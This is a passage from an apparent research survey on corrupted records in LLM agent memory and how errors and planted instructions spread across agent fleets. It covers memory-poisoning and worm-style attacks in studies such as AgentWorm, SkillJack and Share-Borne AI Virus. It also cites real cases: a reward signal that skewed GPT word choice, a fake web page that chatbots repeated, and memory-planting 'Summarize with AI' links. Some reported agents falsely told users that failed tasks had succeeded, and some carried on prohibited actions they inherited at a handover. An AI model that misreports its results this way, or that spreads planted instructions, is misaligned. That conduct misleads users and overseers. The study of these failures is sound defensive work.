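With complete documentation, agents without experience now succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, but those with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%. The 49% comes from tasks in which the agent could see the new field or value in the tool's definition without searching for it. Experience had largely stopped the agents from looking things up. At most 6% of agents with experience, current or outdated, searched the documentation before they acted, while agents without experience always searched it when it was the only place that listed the fields.

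In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agents then told the user that all was well. A monitor that relied on the agents' reports would have missed almost all of these failures.

Xu and colleagues found the same problem with conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills, and it got worse as the number of earlier tasks increased. Announcing the update barely helped. An instruction to read the documentation helped only if it appeared next to the request and the documentation contained the answer. Checking the result afterwards worked, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

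When the researchers wrote the agent's history themselves and included a step in which the agent checked its result, most of the damage disappeared, because the agents copied the check as well. Experiments with hand-written histories may therefore understate the problem. The finding also suggests that adding a similar check to stored procedures could be an easy precaution.

In a fleet, a single change to a widely used tool can simultaneously turn correct records into corrupted entries at every site that depends on it. This can happen without a bad record in a shared store, since each agent may have learned the old interface independently.

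### Errors that agents replay and store again

The records in the previous experiments started out correct, but agents also store their own mistakes and learn from them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this with three agents: one answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. Each agent began with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. The researchers varied which of its own results each agent added to its memory.

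| What the agent added | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Every result | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Results that a language model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Results that a comparison with the correct answer confirmed | 39% | 51% | 63% |

The percentages are success rates. Two of the agents did worse when they stored everything than when they learned nothing. All three did best with strict selection, but it relied on correct answers that a real operator would seldom have.

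Xiong and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call *experience-following*. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent repeats the mistake and may store the result, where later tasks can draw on it.

To check this explanation, the researchers repeated the driving experiment with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. The gap between the two versions' results measures the effect of the stored errors. It widened over time when the agent stored everything or only what a language model approved, so the errors were accumulating.

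They also tried deleting records that had proved unhelpful. Suppose that the agent has retrieved record i in f tasks and that u is the judged quality of its result in each. The system deletes the record if f exceeds a minimum number and

(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_f) / f ≤ β

where β is a threshold. With correct answers as the judge, this raised the success rates to 43%, 52% and 68%. With a language model as the judge, it helped slightly on hospital records but reduced the success rate from 37% to 34% in driving and from 61% to 53% on network attacks. An unreliable judge admits bad records to the memory and then also deletes good ones.

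But not every failure of an agent with memory comes from a bad record. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 355 failures on tasks that the same agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. The failures covered five ways of turning past runs into memory. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one to find where they diverged.

| Judged cause | Failures |
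|---|---|
| The agent followed a wrong memory item | 70 |
| It applied a valid item to the wrong situation | 41 |
| It misused a valid item | 45 |
| It followed an item although a better one was available | 28 |
| No link to memory | 171 |

Memory played a part in 52% of the failures, but only the first two rows, 31% of the total, involve a corrupted entry. Chance also plays a large role. When Lee and colleagues ran the agent again without memory, it failed on 9.7% of the tasks it had previously solved in most attempts. An operator who wants to know whether a memory record causes errors therefore needs to compare repeated runs with and without it.

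Wrong items arise easily because the agent usually knows only whether a past run succeeded and has to guess which of its many actions made the difference. In one household simulation, an agent concluded that a task involving a lamp was complete once the object lay beside the lit lamp. The run it had learned from contradicted this rule, but the next agent saw only the rule. When agents had access to the original runs, the number of failures that the judge attributed to wrong or misapplied items fell from 26 to 13.

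### Can an error return after its record is gone?

Keeping the original runs can create a problem of its own. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call *error reproduction*:

1. The agent derives a faulty rule from past runs and stores it.
2. It follows the rule in a new task, and the system stores a record of that run.
3. Someone deletes the rule, but the run remains.
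4. The agent later derives lessons from the run and arrives at the same faulty rule again.

The agent can carry out step 4 without seeing the old rule, so deleting the rule can appear to work until the agent next reviews its past work. Even a search for all rules derived from the faulty one could miss the runs that might lead the agent to form that rule again.

The evidence that faulty rules lead agents to derive more faulty rules is still weak. Wang and colleagues labelled a rule as suspect if the agent succeeded less often on tasks for which it had retrieved the rule. In most of six settings, rules derived under the influence of suspect rules were more often suspect themselves, with a gap of up to 55 percentage points. But the comparison does not account for task difficulty. Hard tasks could lead agents to retrieve certain rules and also make those rules look harmful. The paper gives no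 group sizes, and it presents the result as an association.

A more direct experiment compared agents that stored the rules they derived with agents that used each rule for one task and then discarded it. Both kept the records of their runs. Discarding the rules improved the success rate in all four settings. The largest gain was for Llama 4 Scout on household tasks, from 27% to 55%, and the smallest was for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks, from 93% to 96%. This suggests that stored rules can do harm, but it does not show whether the harm comes from error reproduction or from agents reusing bad rules.

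Discarding rules is not always best either. In a separate test on an online shopping task, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 38.7% of the time when it kept all its rules and 46% when another model screened them first. Rules can be useful if someone checks them, and an agent that rederives its rules each time can still learn from flawed runs.

### Which failures need an attacker?

Few of the failures in these experiments strictly require an attacker. A hidden order to forward invoices to a stranger does, because someone has to plant it and tune its wording so that a particular memory system stores and retrieves it. But a false fact can also come from an honest mistake. In one attack by Torres and colleagues, an email claims that a coworker has a new address, and the agent later sends messages there. A coworker who mistypes their own new address could cause the same misdirected email.

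| Corrupted record | Needs an attacker? | Would a filter for malicious instructions look for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden order to act for an outsider | Yes | Yes |
| False fact, such as a wrong email address | No | Only if the wording is suspicious |
| One user's definition applied to everyone | No | No |
| Outdated description of a tool or project | No | No |
| Faulty rule from the agent's own past work | No | No |

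Once retrieved, honest mistakes may be more likely than planted instructions to be followed. In MemoryDojo, agents obeyed the untuned malicious instruction after at most 24% of retrievals. In Xu and colleagues' tests with incomplete documentation, agents with outdated experience repeated the old usage every time. A possible reason is that an outdated record describes a way to do what the user wants, while a malicious instruction usually calls for something the user did not request. The size of the difference is uncertain because the two studies used different models and tasks, and in Xu and colleagues' main tests the earlier task was still in the conversation.

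Filters against malicious instructions often miss planted records that look ordinary. Dash and colleagues tested four such filters. The best caught 84% of attacks that used explicit commands or other recognisable patterns, but only 43% of those written as plausible facts, past experiences or procedures. Retraining or adapting three of the filters to memory poisoning did little to improve their overall detection rates.

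Checking where a record came from does not catch honest mistakes either. Peng and colleagues tested MemLineage, a defence that screens records by their origin and history, on their series of four coding tasks. The agent completed 1% of the later tasks correctly and safely, the same as with no defence. An untampered record from a trusted source can still be out of date. Retraining the model would not remove that record, as in Ahad and colleagues' example of a hypothetical company.

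## Experiments on spread from agent to agent

A bad record in one agent's private memory affects only that agent until the agent writes the error into something other agents read, such as a message, a shared file or a reusable procedure.

### Broadcast and contagion

In a *broadcast*, many sites read the same corrupted entry. As in the exposure chain, lower adoption reduces the harm proportionally, but there is no adoption level below which the error dies out by itself.

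In *contagion*, each agent that adopts the entry produces new copies for others to read. How far the error spreads depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of other agents to which each affected agent passes the error. The error dies out if R is below 1, because each round of copying affects fewer agents than the last, but it can spread through much of the fleet if R is above 1.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a broadcast. They first measured how three language models reacted to a fake headline about a stock, and all three sold their whole holding. They then let simulated agents trade according to these decisions. With 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in every run, although no agent passed it on. There was no threshold for spread, but the market crashed only when enough agents read the headline. With 200 agents that followed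 DeepSeek's decisions, it crashed in 93% of runs when all of them read the headline and in none when only half did. Crashes were also less frequent when agents traded at different intervals, falling to 13% of runs when each of 400 agents traded on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes.

In the simulation, the effect can also spread through the market price, without any copy of the entry. Agents that sell push the price down, and other agents then sell because the price is falling. Even without a fake headline, 400 agents of this kind deepened a simulated crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. A search of their memories for a false entry would find nothing, because each agent reacted correctly to a real price.

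### Contacts, adoption and recovery

A simple model of contagion needs three numbers. Let c be the number of other agents that read an affected agent's output in one cycle, such as a day. Let a be the probability that a reader adopts the error and passes it on, and let γ be the probability that an affected agent recovers in a given cycle, either by correcting itself or because someone cleans its memory. An agent then stays affected for 1/γ cycles on average, so

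R = c a / γ

Suppose that a is 10% and that each affected agent has one contact per day. If 20% of affected agents recover each day, an agent averages 5 contacts before it recovers, and R is 0.5. If only 5% recover each day, it averages 20 contacts, and R is 2. The agents are equally easy to mislead in both cases, but the operator takes four times as long to correct them in the second.

At R = 0.5, one affected agent results in an average of 1/(1 − R) = 2 affected agents, including itself. At R = 2, the expected number of new cases doubles with each round of copying. Growth slows as more contacts are with agents that already have the error. Once half the fleet has it, each affected agent passes it to only one new agent on average.

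An outbreak can also die out early by luck. Wang and Saxena calculate the probability q of this as the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

q = (1 − a + a q)^k

where k is the number of contacts an agent has while affected. For the outbreak to end, each contact must either fail or start a chain that itself dies out. With a = 10% and exactly 20 contacts per agent, q is about 0.18, so a single affected agent has an 82% chance of starting a lasting outbreak.

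The same improvement can therefore have very different effects on broadcast and contagion. If better training lowers adoption from 10% to 4%, a broadcast still does 40% of its former harm, but in the example with 20 contacts, R falls from 2 to 0.8 and the outbreak ends.

### Fleets with several kinds of agent

A single R assumes that all agents are alike. For mixed fleets, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, use a table of numbers called a next-generation matrix, which is standard in the study of epidemics. Each entry gives the average number of agents of type b that one affected agent of type a goes on to affect:

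K_ba = (λ_ab / γ_a) × q_ab

Here λ_ab is the rate at which an affected agent of type a passes material to agents of type b, γ_a is its recovery rate, and q_ab is the probability of adoption. Multiplying the current numbers of affected agents by K gives the expected numbers in the next round. After several rounds, the growth per round settles at the largest eigenvalue of K, which serves as R for the whole fleet.

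For example, suppose that half the agents run on a resistant model that adopts the error 2% of the time, and half on a susceptible one that adopts it 12% of the time. Each affected agent has 10 contacts before it recovers. If these divide evenly between the two types, R is 5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.12 = 0.7, and the error dies out. Now suppose that nine of the ten contacts are with agents of the same type:

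| Affected agent | New resistant agents affected | New susceptible agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 9 × 0.02 = 0.18 | 1 × 0.12 = 0.12 |
| Susceptible | 1 × 0.02 = 0.02 | 9 × 0.12 = 1.08 |

The largest eigenvalue is now about 1.08, so the error can sustain itself among the susceptible agents. Average adoption across the two types is 7% in both cases, so an operator who knew only that average would miss the danger.

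Wu and colleagues focus mainly on outbreaks that start without an attacker. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a harmful course of action at each decision, a fleet has a 63% chance of at least one such start over 100,000 independent decisions. The outcome then depends on whether other agents follow.

To test this, the researchers built 20 scenarios in which one agent took over a task from another. The history it received ended just before a prohibited action, and its only instruction was to continue. Four model setups carried out the action in 40% to 95% of scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same action directly. Agents that rarely start a harmful action may therefore still continue one. However, the experiment covered only one handover, and a modified model had written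 the harmful histories. The researchers did not test whether the second agent would pass the behaviour to a third, so the percentages are not values of a.

### Do more links spread more errors?

Agents exchange messages partly to correct each other, so cutting links can also do harm. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, model this trade-off. If every agent has k links, each link carries an average exposure τ while an agent is spreading a false claim, and a share q of exposed agents adopt it, then

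R = q τ k

In one example, 32 agents are each independently right 65% of the time, and every agent takes the majority view of itself and its neighbours. An agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. With τ = 0.12, a network with that many links keeps R below 1 only if fewer than 52% of exposed agents adopt a false claim. If two thirds adopt it, no network can both reach 90% accuracy and keep R below 1. The links are probably less useful than this example suggests, because it assumes that agents err independently, and models tend to make the same mistakes.

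The formula applies to agents that send every message to all their neighbours. If an agent can send only a fixed number of messages, each extra link leaves fewer for the others, so R stays the same however many links there are. Limiting the total number of recipients an agent can reach may therefore reduce spread more than making the network sparser.

Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3. They gave one agent a false answer to a made-up question and counted how many of its neighbours accepted it. Over 36 questions, an average of 0.67 neighbours accepted the answer when each agent had two links, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. Exactly a third of the neighbours accepted it in each case, so the increase came entirely from exposing more of them. On 12 questions, the researchers followed the error until it stopped spreading. It reached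 20% of the other agents when each agent had two links, and 33% when each had four or five.

The experiment's design made the adoption rate constant. Each agent saw a stated reliability for its own source and for the neighbour's report, and the model always chose the more reliable one. The experiment confirms that links expose agents to false claims, but it does not show how often agents believe them in ordinary work.

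### Private assistants that share files

The best-known early demonstration of contagion is *Agent Smith* (2024). As Wang and Saxena describe, it placed one manipulated image in the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million. The agents chatted in pairs, and the image spread exponentially until it affected almost all of them.

More recent experiments use agents that have ordinary office tools and less convenient ways to reach each other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated 36 groups of 3 to 12 people, in which each person had a personal assistant. The assistants had private memories and could not message each other, so information passed between them only when one read a file that another had written. At the start, one file contained planted text with a goal, ranging from a false preference to a harmful action, and instructions to carry that goal into later files.

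| Model | Assistants that stored the goal | Runs in which the goal passed from one assistant to another | Runs with a chain of at least four assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |

Two conditions helped the attack considerably. The researchers tuned the planted text to each model, which took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The assistants also sent each new file to an outside service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the planted text. This prevented most of the damage that rewording would have done to the text.

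In a version without the service, tested on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 21% of assistants stored both the goal and the instructions for spreading it. With the service, 32% to 73% did so across the four models in the table. This comparison doesn't isolate the service's effect, because the models differed too. Without the service, the text spread less mainly because assistants left it out of new files. Those that had it in memory omitted it from 32% of the files they wrote at the first step of a chain and from about 65% at the next two. An honest mistake has no outside service to restore it and no instructions to copy it, so the 98% figure is a poor guide to how far such a mistake would spread.

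Lack of exposure to the planted text limited the spread more than resistance to it did. When an assistant read a file containing the text, it adopted the goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of the files that unaffected assistants read contained the text.

The researchers estimated R in larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three planted files per group. On average, each assistant affected in the first 15 time steps went on to affect between 1.3 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 2.1 (Kimi-K2.6) others. These averages come from 19 to 30 early cases per model, and a single assistant that affected 19 others raised the figure for Kimi-K2.6. R exceeded 1 partly because the researchers had arranged the contacts between assistants so that outbreaks would neither die out nor affect everyone too easily.

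Despite these values of R, the number of affected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this to the limited number of file exchanges and the shrinking pool of unaffected assistants. The groups were also too small to show much exponential growth. If three initial cases each affect 1.66 others (the average across the models), and each of those does the same, copying reaches all 30 assistants in three rounds. Growth could accelerate for longer in a larger fleet.

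Agents also vary widely around the average R. Of the affected assistants, 53% affected no others, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single file directly affected 14 assistants over 41 time steps. Those 14 and the assistants they went on to affect made up 22 of the 30 cases. A widely read file can thus affect many assistants directly, and it can affect an assistant again after someone has cleaned that assistant's memory. Checking the most widely read files first could prevent a large share of the spread.

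### AgentWorm: measurements and projection

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested spread between OpenClaw agents that meet in shared chat channels. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the planted instructions in its core configuration file, acted on them after a restart and then passed them on. This happened in 63% of 2,250 trials, with rates from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

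The success rates depended on repeated attempts. Each trial allowed up to three, with up to eight conversational turns in each. On the first attempt alone, the rates were 22% for Kimi-K2.5 and 62% for Minimax-M2.5.

The researchers also followed 90 chains for up to five steps. The chains averaged 4.1 steps when agents passed on a link to a web page and 4.8 when they recommended an add-on package, because the content stayed the same. The average was 3.0 when agents had to write out the instructions themselves, because the wording became vaguer and less authoritative with each copy.

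One defence blocked the commands that the planted instructions called for. No agent carried out those commands, but agents still passed the instructions on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the block. A monitor that checks only for harmful commands would miss agents that pass the instructions on without carrying them out. Running all the agent's tools in an isolated container stopped the spread, because changes to the configuration file disappeared at the end of the session.

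These measurements come from a test environment. Zhang and colleagues also projected what might happen among 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations. They combined the measured success rates with the assumptions that every affected agent contacts five others per cycle and that either 5% or 50% of affected agents recover per cycle. The projection levels off when each affected agent causes one new case before it recovers.

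| Assumed contacts per cycle | Assumed recovery per cycle | Success rate used | Projected share of agents affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 40–84%, by model | 95–97% |
| 5 | 50% | 40–84%, by model | 37–58% |
| 1 | 50% | 63%, average | 0% |

The share of agents affected can therefore range from almost all to none, depending on numbers that the researchers did not measure. The paper's headline reproduction number of 4.2 is 5 contacts times a success rate of 0.84, so it covers only the new cases per cycle. An agent that stays affected for 20 cycles would cause many more. The paper's own conversion to a lifetime figure gives 21 to 32 new cases for the five models at 5% recovery.

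Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower than in their tests because busy channels contain many other messages, people may notice a suspicious request, and some operators change the default settings. The projection also assumes that all 40,000 agents are equally well connected and that they all run the same model in each scenario.

### Bad records that become skills

Of the three ways to pass on the instructions, add-on packages worked best, with an 82% success rate. These packages contain *skills*, which are reusable procedures. Agents also write skills from records of their own past work, so a bad record can lead to a bad skill.

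Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, gave two skill-writing systems 65 task records in which a harmful step was presented as routine work, such as a backup. A language-model judge flagged 98.5% of the original records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that one system, SkillX, made from them. With the other, Anything2Skill, the rate fell from 100% to 44.4%. The skills' harmless-sounding names and descriptions were part of the reason. In a sample of 30 skills from SkillX, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only their content and 10% when it saw the complete skills. A check that works well on raw records may therefore miss harmful steps in the skills an agent writes from them.

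The skills also remained after the researchers deleted their source records. In a test with 25 tasks, SkillX selected a skill classed as harmful for 10 of them before the deletion and for 8 afterwards.

The experiment shows that harmful skills can survive, but it gives little idea of how often they would cause harm in practice. In a separate test, SkillX selected a harmful skill for 56.2% of the tasks aimed at the planted behaviour and for 20% of unrelated tasks. However, 305 of the 356 skills in that test's library came from poisoned records. The researchers scored the selected skills with automated checks and did not carry out the actions. They also used only one language model.

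When agents share a skill library, one agent's bad skill reaches all the others. If agents have to pass the skill on one by one, it may not get far. *EVOMAL* (2026) studies poisoned skill files in coding agents. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an extension of that work tested spread through social media posts but did not achieve a second step.

### How much do real deployments reveal?

The two numbers that determine whether copying takes off, contacts and recovery, have not yet been measured in working fleets. Wu and colleagues list both among the quantities that require experiments on instrumented groups of agents. Wang and Saxena likewise say the field lacks a reproduction number for real channels.

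Some evidence shows that agents can contact each other where operators may not expect it. Wu and colleagues examined 14 agent-testing setups from public code repositories. In one, two containers meant to run separate tasks could exchange data over a default network. In another, each task group had its own network, which blocked the transfer. Such an audit can find paths between agents, but it does not show how often agents use them.

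Zhang and colleagues searched GitHub for public OpenClaw configuration files and found that none of the 36 user backups and 14 active deployments had tool isolation switched on. This gives a little support to their assumption that many agents are vulnerable, but people who publish their configuration files may differ from other users.

The available adoption rates come from laboratory tests and often measure something slightly different from adoption. Wang and Saxena, for example, use the rate at which models obey instructions hidden in outside content. That rate was 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in the test they cite, which would put R just above 1 with ten readers. The true rate of spread should be lower, because an agent that obeys an instruction does not necessarily pass it on.

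Recovery is the least certain of the three. In all 90 trials of the AgentWorm tests, the planted instructions were still in the configuration file after five restarts. In the shared-file simulations, assistants kept nearly all planted goals for at least 15 time steps. These results suggest that agents seldom correct themselves, but nobody in the simulations was trying to remove the planted goals. In a real fleet, recovery depends largely on how soon staff notice the error and whether they find every copy. Operators could estimate contacts from logs of which agent read which file. They could estimate recovery from the time between an agent's first use of a bad entry and the entry's removal.

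## Cases from deployed systems

In the experiments, the researchers knew which entry was bad because they had put it there. An operator usually has to trace odd behaviour in a live product back to its cause. Most operators don't publish how they did this, but a few have given dates, numbers and an explanation of what went wrong.

### A reward signal that favoured goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, and OpenAI began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of the model's metaphors asked colleagues to check those words too. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming at the time, and the cause stayed unknown for months.

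With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed many more creatures. This time the company broke the figures down by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. One option, called "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. It produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Per response, "goblin" therefore came up

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as often with the Nerdy personality as without it. The average over all responses was only about three times the rate outside the personality, so a chart of that average would have given little idea of how strong the habit was in one setting.

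The system prompt explained part of the habit. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare responses with and without creature words that the model had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creature words higher. The fault was in the scoring, so there was no single bad example to delete.

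OpenAI had applied this signal only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit also appeared without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. One reason is that all personalities run on the same weights. Another may be that OpenAI reuses some of the model's own responses as examples for later fine-tuning, so the rewarded habit could return in the training text. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. The wider investigation also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as overused, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

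The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. OpenAI writes that the results suggest a transfer from the Nerdy training, but it does not report the direct test of training a second model without the faulty signal.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 fell. Retiring the personality alone would have removed about two thirds of them, since the other third came from users who hadn't selected it. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy option.

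Employees who tested GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the problem immediately, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted on 28 April, was to avoid mentioning goblins, pigeons and other animals unless they were unmistakably relevant to the user's request. Five months after the first measurement, the company was suppressing the habit in its newest model through the prompt, without changing the weights.

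By then outsiders had noticed the habit too. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Arena, a site where users compare models, confirmed it from its own traffic, which carried no such instruction. The post also describes about an hour of failed attempts to get a goblin out of GPT models in simple one-message chats. Both results can be right. If a habit shows up in one response in 1,000, someone who tries 100 chats has only about a 10% chance of seeing it, while a company with millions of logged responses can measure it precisely. Outsiders could confirm that the habit existed but could only guess at the cause. One suggestion was that the model was trying too hard to write well. Only OpenAI could see the reward scores that established the cause.

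OpenAI had recognised the fault in its April 2025 update within days, because users objected to the model's flattery. By contrast, a single mention of a goblin is harmless and even charming, as OpenAI notes, so no individual response looked like an error. The investigators were also lucky that the habit involved an unusual word they could count. If a reward signal slightly favoured overconfident medical advice, investigators would have no such word to search for.

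### A web page that chatbots repeated within a day

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily a false web page could change what AI systems tell other people. He published an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website and ranked himself first. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the page credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the nonexistent 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International. He also listed invented reporters and real ones who had given him permission.

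Germain says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were presenting his ranking as fact within 24 hours. Google repeated it almost word for word in the Gemini app and in AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Gizmodo leaves open whether Claude was better at spotting false pages or just slower to pick this one up. Only the first would offer some protection against the next false page.

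The page easily met both conditions for a wrong answer. Hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so the page had almost no competitors in the search results, and the models had no knowledge of their own that contradicted it. For the same reason, the false answer probably reached almost no one until the story became news. Any of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users could have received it, but only if they had asked the question.

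Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page naming herself the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain. He suspects that his page had more weight in search because other sites had written about it, including the BBC, whose article repeated the claim to say it was false. If he is right, a public correction can at first make the corrupted entry easier to retrieve.

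Gizmodo later repeated the question. According to Google's new summary, no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT gave a ranking of well-known reporters that it labelled hypothetical. When pressed for real information, it described Germain's win as a claim from a single misleading or humorous source and linked to his page and to later coverage. The false page was still online and ChatGPT could still find it. One difference was that the search now also returned articles explaining the hoax.

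Few false pages attract that kind of attention, and publicity about one evidently did not stop the same method from working with another. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police officers who use hula hoops. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for it during their conversation, Google's summary repeated it, with officers' names and details of their routines.

Commercial pages are more worrying because people do ask the questions they cover. Gizmodo reports that Germain found AI answers repeating a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies have no side effects. For questions about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts, the answers drew on press releases from businesses that ranked highly in them. Germain also cites a study in which about 44% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for the best product of some kind relied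 on a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first. A fact-checker may find nothing to refute in such a post. Readers would discount it if they saw whose website it was on, but Germain says people seldom follow the links in AI answers.

Google has since extended its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate the AI responses in its search engine. The trade publication PPC Land reports that the company's documentation also addresses inauthentic mentions of products in blogs, videos and forums. Gizmodo explains that sites that break the rules can drop in the rankings or disappear from the results. The policy therefore acts on retrieval, and how well it works depends on whether Google's automated systems and reviewers recognise the manipulation.

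A spam policy also does little about pages that were never meant to deceive a search engine. When AI Overviews first appeared, one recommended mixing glue into pizza cheese to keep it from sliding off, and another advised eating at least one small rock a day. In January 2026, Google withdrew some summaries on liver-related searches, but only after the Guardian reported that they contained inaccurate health information.

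### Recommendations planted in assistants' memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant favourable statements about themselves in assistants' memory, where the statements can outlast a change in the search results. The companies use the "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites. These buttons are links that open the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the expected request for a summary, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. This instruction is visible in the link's address, but few people would look there.

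Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and identified 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some prompts asked for trust and also supplied a complete sales pitch for the assistant to store. A free software package, CiteMET, provides ready-made code for the buttons, which probably explains why so many of the prompts are similar.

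These figures count attempts. For a planted recommendation to do harm, a user has to click the link, the assistant has to store the statement, and the stored statement has to change a later answer. Microsoft's evidence becomes thinner at each step:

| Step | What Microsoft reports |
|---|---|
| A company circulates a link with a memory instruction | 50 different prompts from 31 companies |
| A user clicks the link | A database query that finds such clicks, but no count of them |
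| The assistant stores the statement | A demonstration with a fictional website |
| The stored statement changes a recommendation | Invented examples, such as a finance chief who chooses the wrong supplier |

Microsoft adds that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that testers could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. In laboratory experiments, agents have stored planted text and acted on it, but the conditions differed from those of a consumer assistant, so the experiments' success rates can't fill the gaps in the table.

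The count could understate the problem because it leaves out buttons that people saw on websites but that never appeared in an email. It could also overstate the problem, since a prompt that one company sent to a dozen people counts as much as one that reached a million.

One button can reach many users, but each user who clicks it ends up with a separate copy in a private memory. Taking down the button stops new copies but leaves the existing ones. Microsoft advises users to look through the saved memories in their assistant's settings and delete any they don't recognise, which works only for people who suspect something. The company has also added filters to its Copilot assistant that block known patterns of planted instructions, but these would not necessarily remove a statement the assistant had already saved.

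A stored preference can also affect more questions than a stored fact. An instruction to treat a financial blog as the leading authority on investment could influence answers about shares, pensions and cryptocurrency, even if none of them contained a false statement. Microsoft points out that many of the sites also carry user comments and forum posts. An assistant that treats a site as reliable may treat those posts as reliable too.

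Microsoft's security team discovered the practice because it could search a large volume of email for links to AI assistants that contained words such as "remember", "trusted" and "future". An individual user would have seen only a useful button and, perhaps weeks later, a confident recommendation.

### Data files that went around the staged release

Operators of ordinary software have long dealt with faults that reach every machine at once. Their main protection is *staged release*, in which engineers install a new version on a few machines, watch for problems and then extend it to larger groups. In three large outages, the operator released its code in stages, but a bad data file reached the whole fleet without staging.

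| Operator and date | Time until the operator withdrew the bad data or stopped most of the failures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | After ten days, about 99% as many Windows installations online as before the update |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | About 2 hours in all regions but one | 3 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours | About 5½ hours |

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system on its customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the program went first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike separately sent out data files describing the suspicious behaviour the program should look for, and did so quickly to protect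 customers against new attacks. These files had to pass an automated validator, but they were not released in stages and customers could not delay them. Customers who had stayed on an older version still received the faulty file, and their computers were at risk if that version was 7.11 or later.

The fault had been present since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces it to a mismatch between the definition of one type of data file, which listed 21 input fields, and the program, which supplied only 20 values. In the tests and in the first files of this type, the entry for the 21st field was a wildcard, which accepts anything, so the program never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July, a new file contained a specific criterion for that field. When the program tried to look up a 21st value, it read past the end of its list in memory and crashed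 Windows. The validator had approved the file because it was also designed for 21 values.

A CrowdStrike file crashed millions of computers around the world, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not restart those that had crashed. Several earlier files of the same type had worked without trouble, and the company cites that record as one reason it released the new ones. It now also releases data files in stages, lets customers decide when to accept them, and tests every field with a non-wildcard value.

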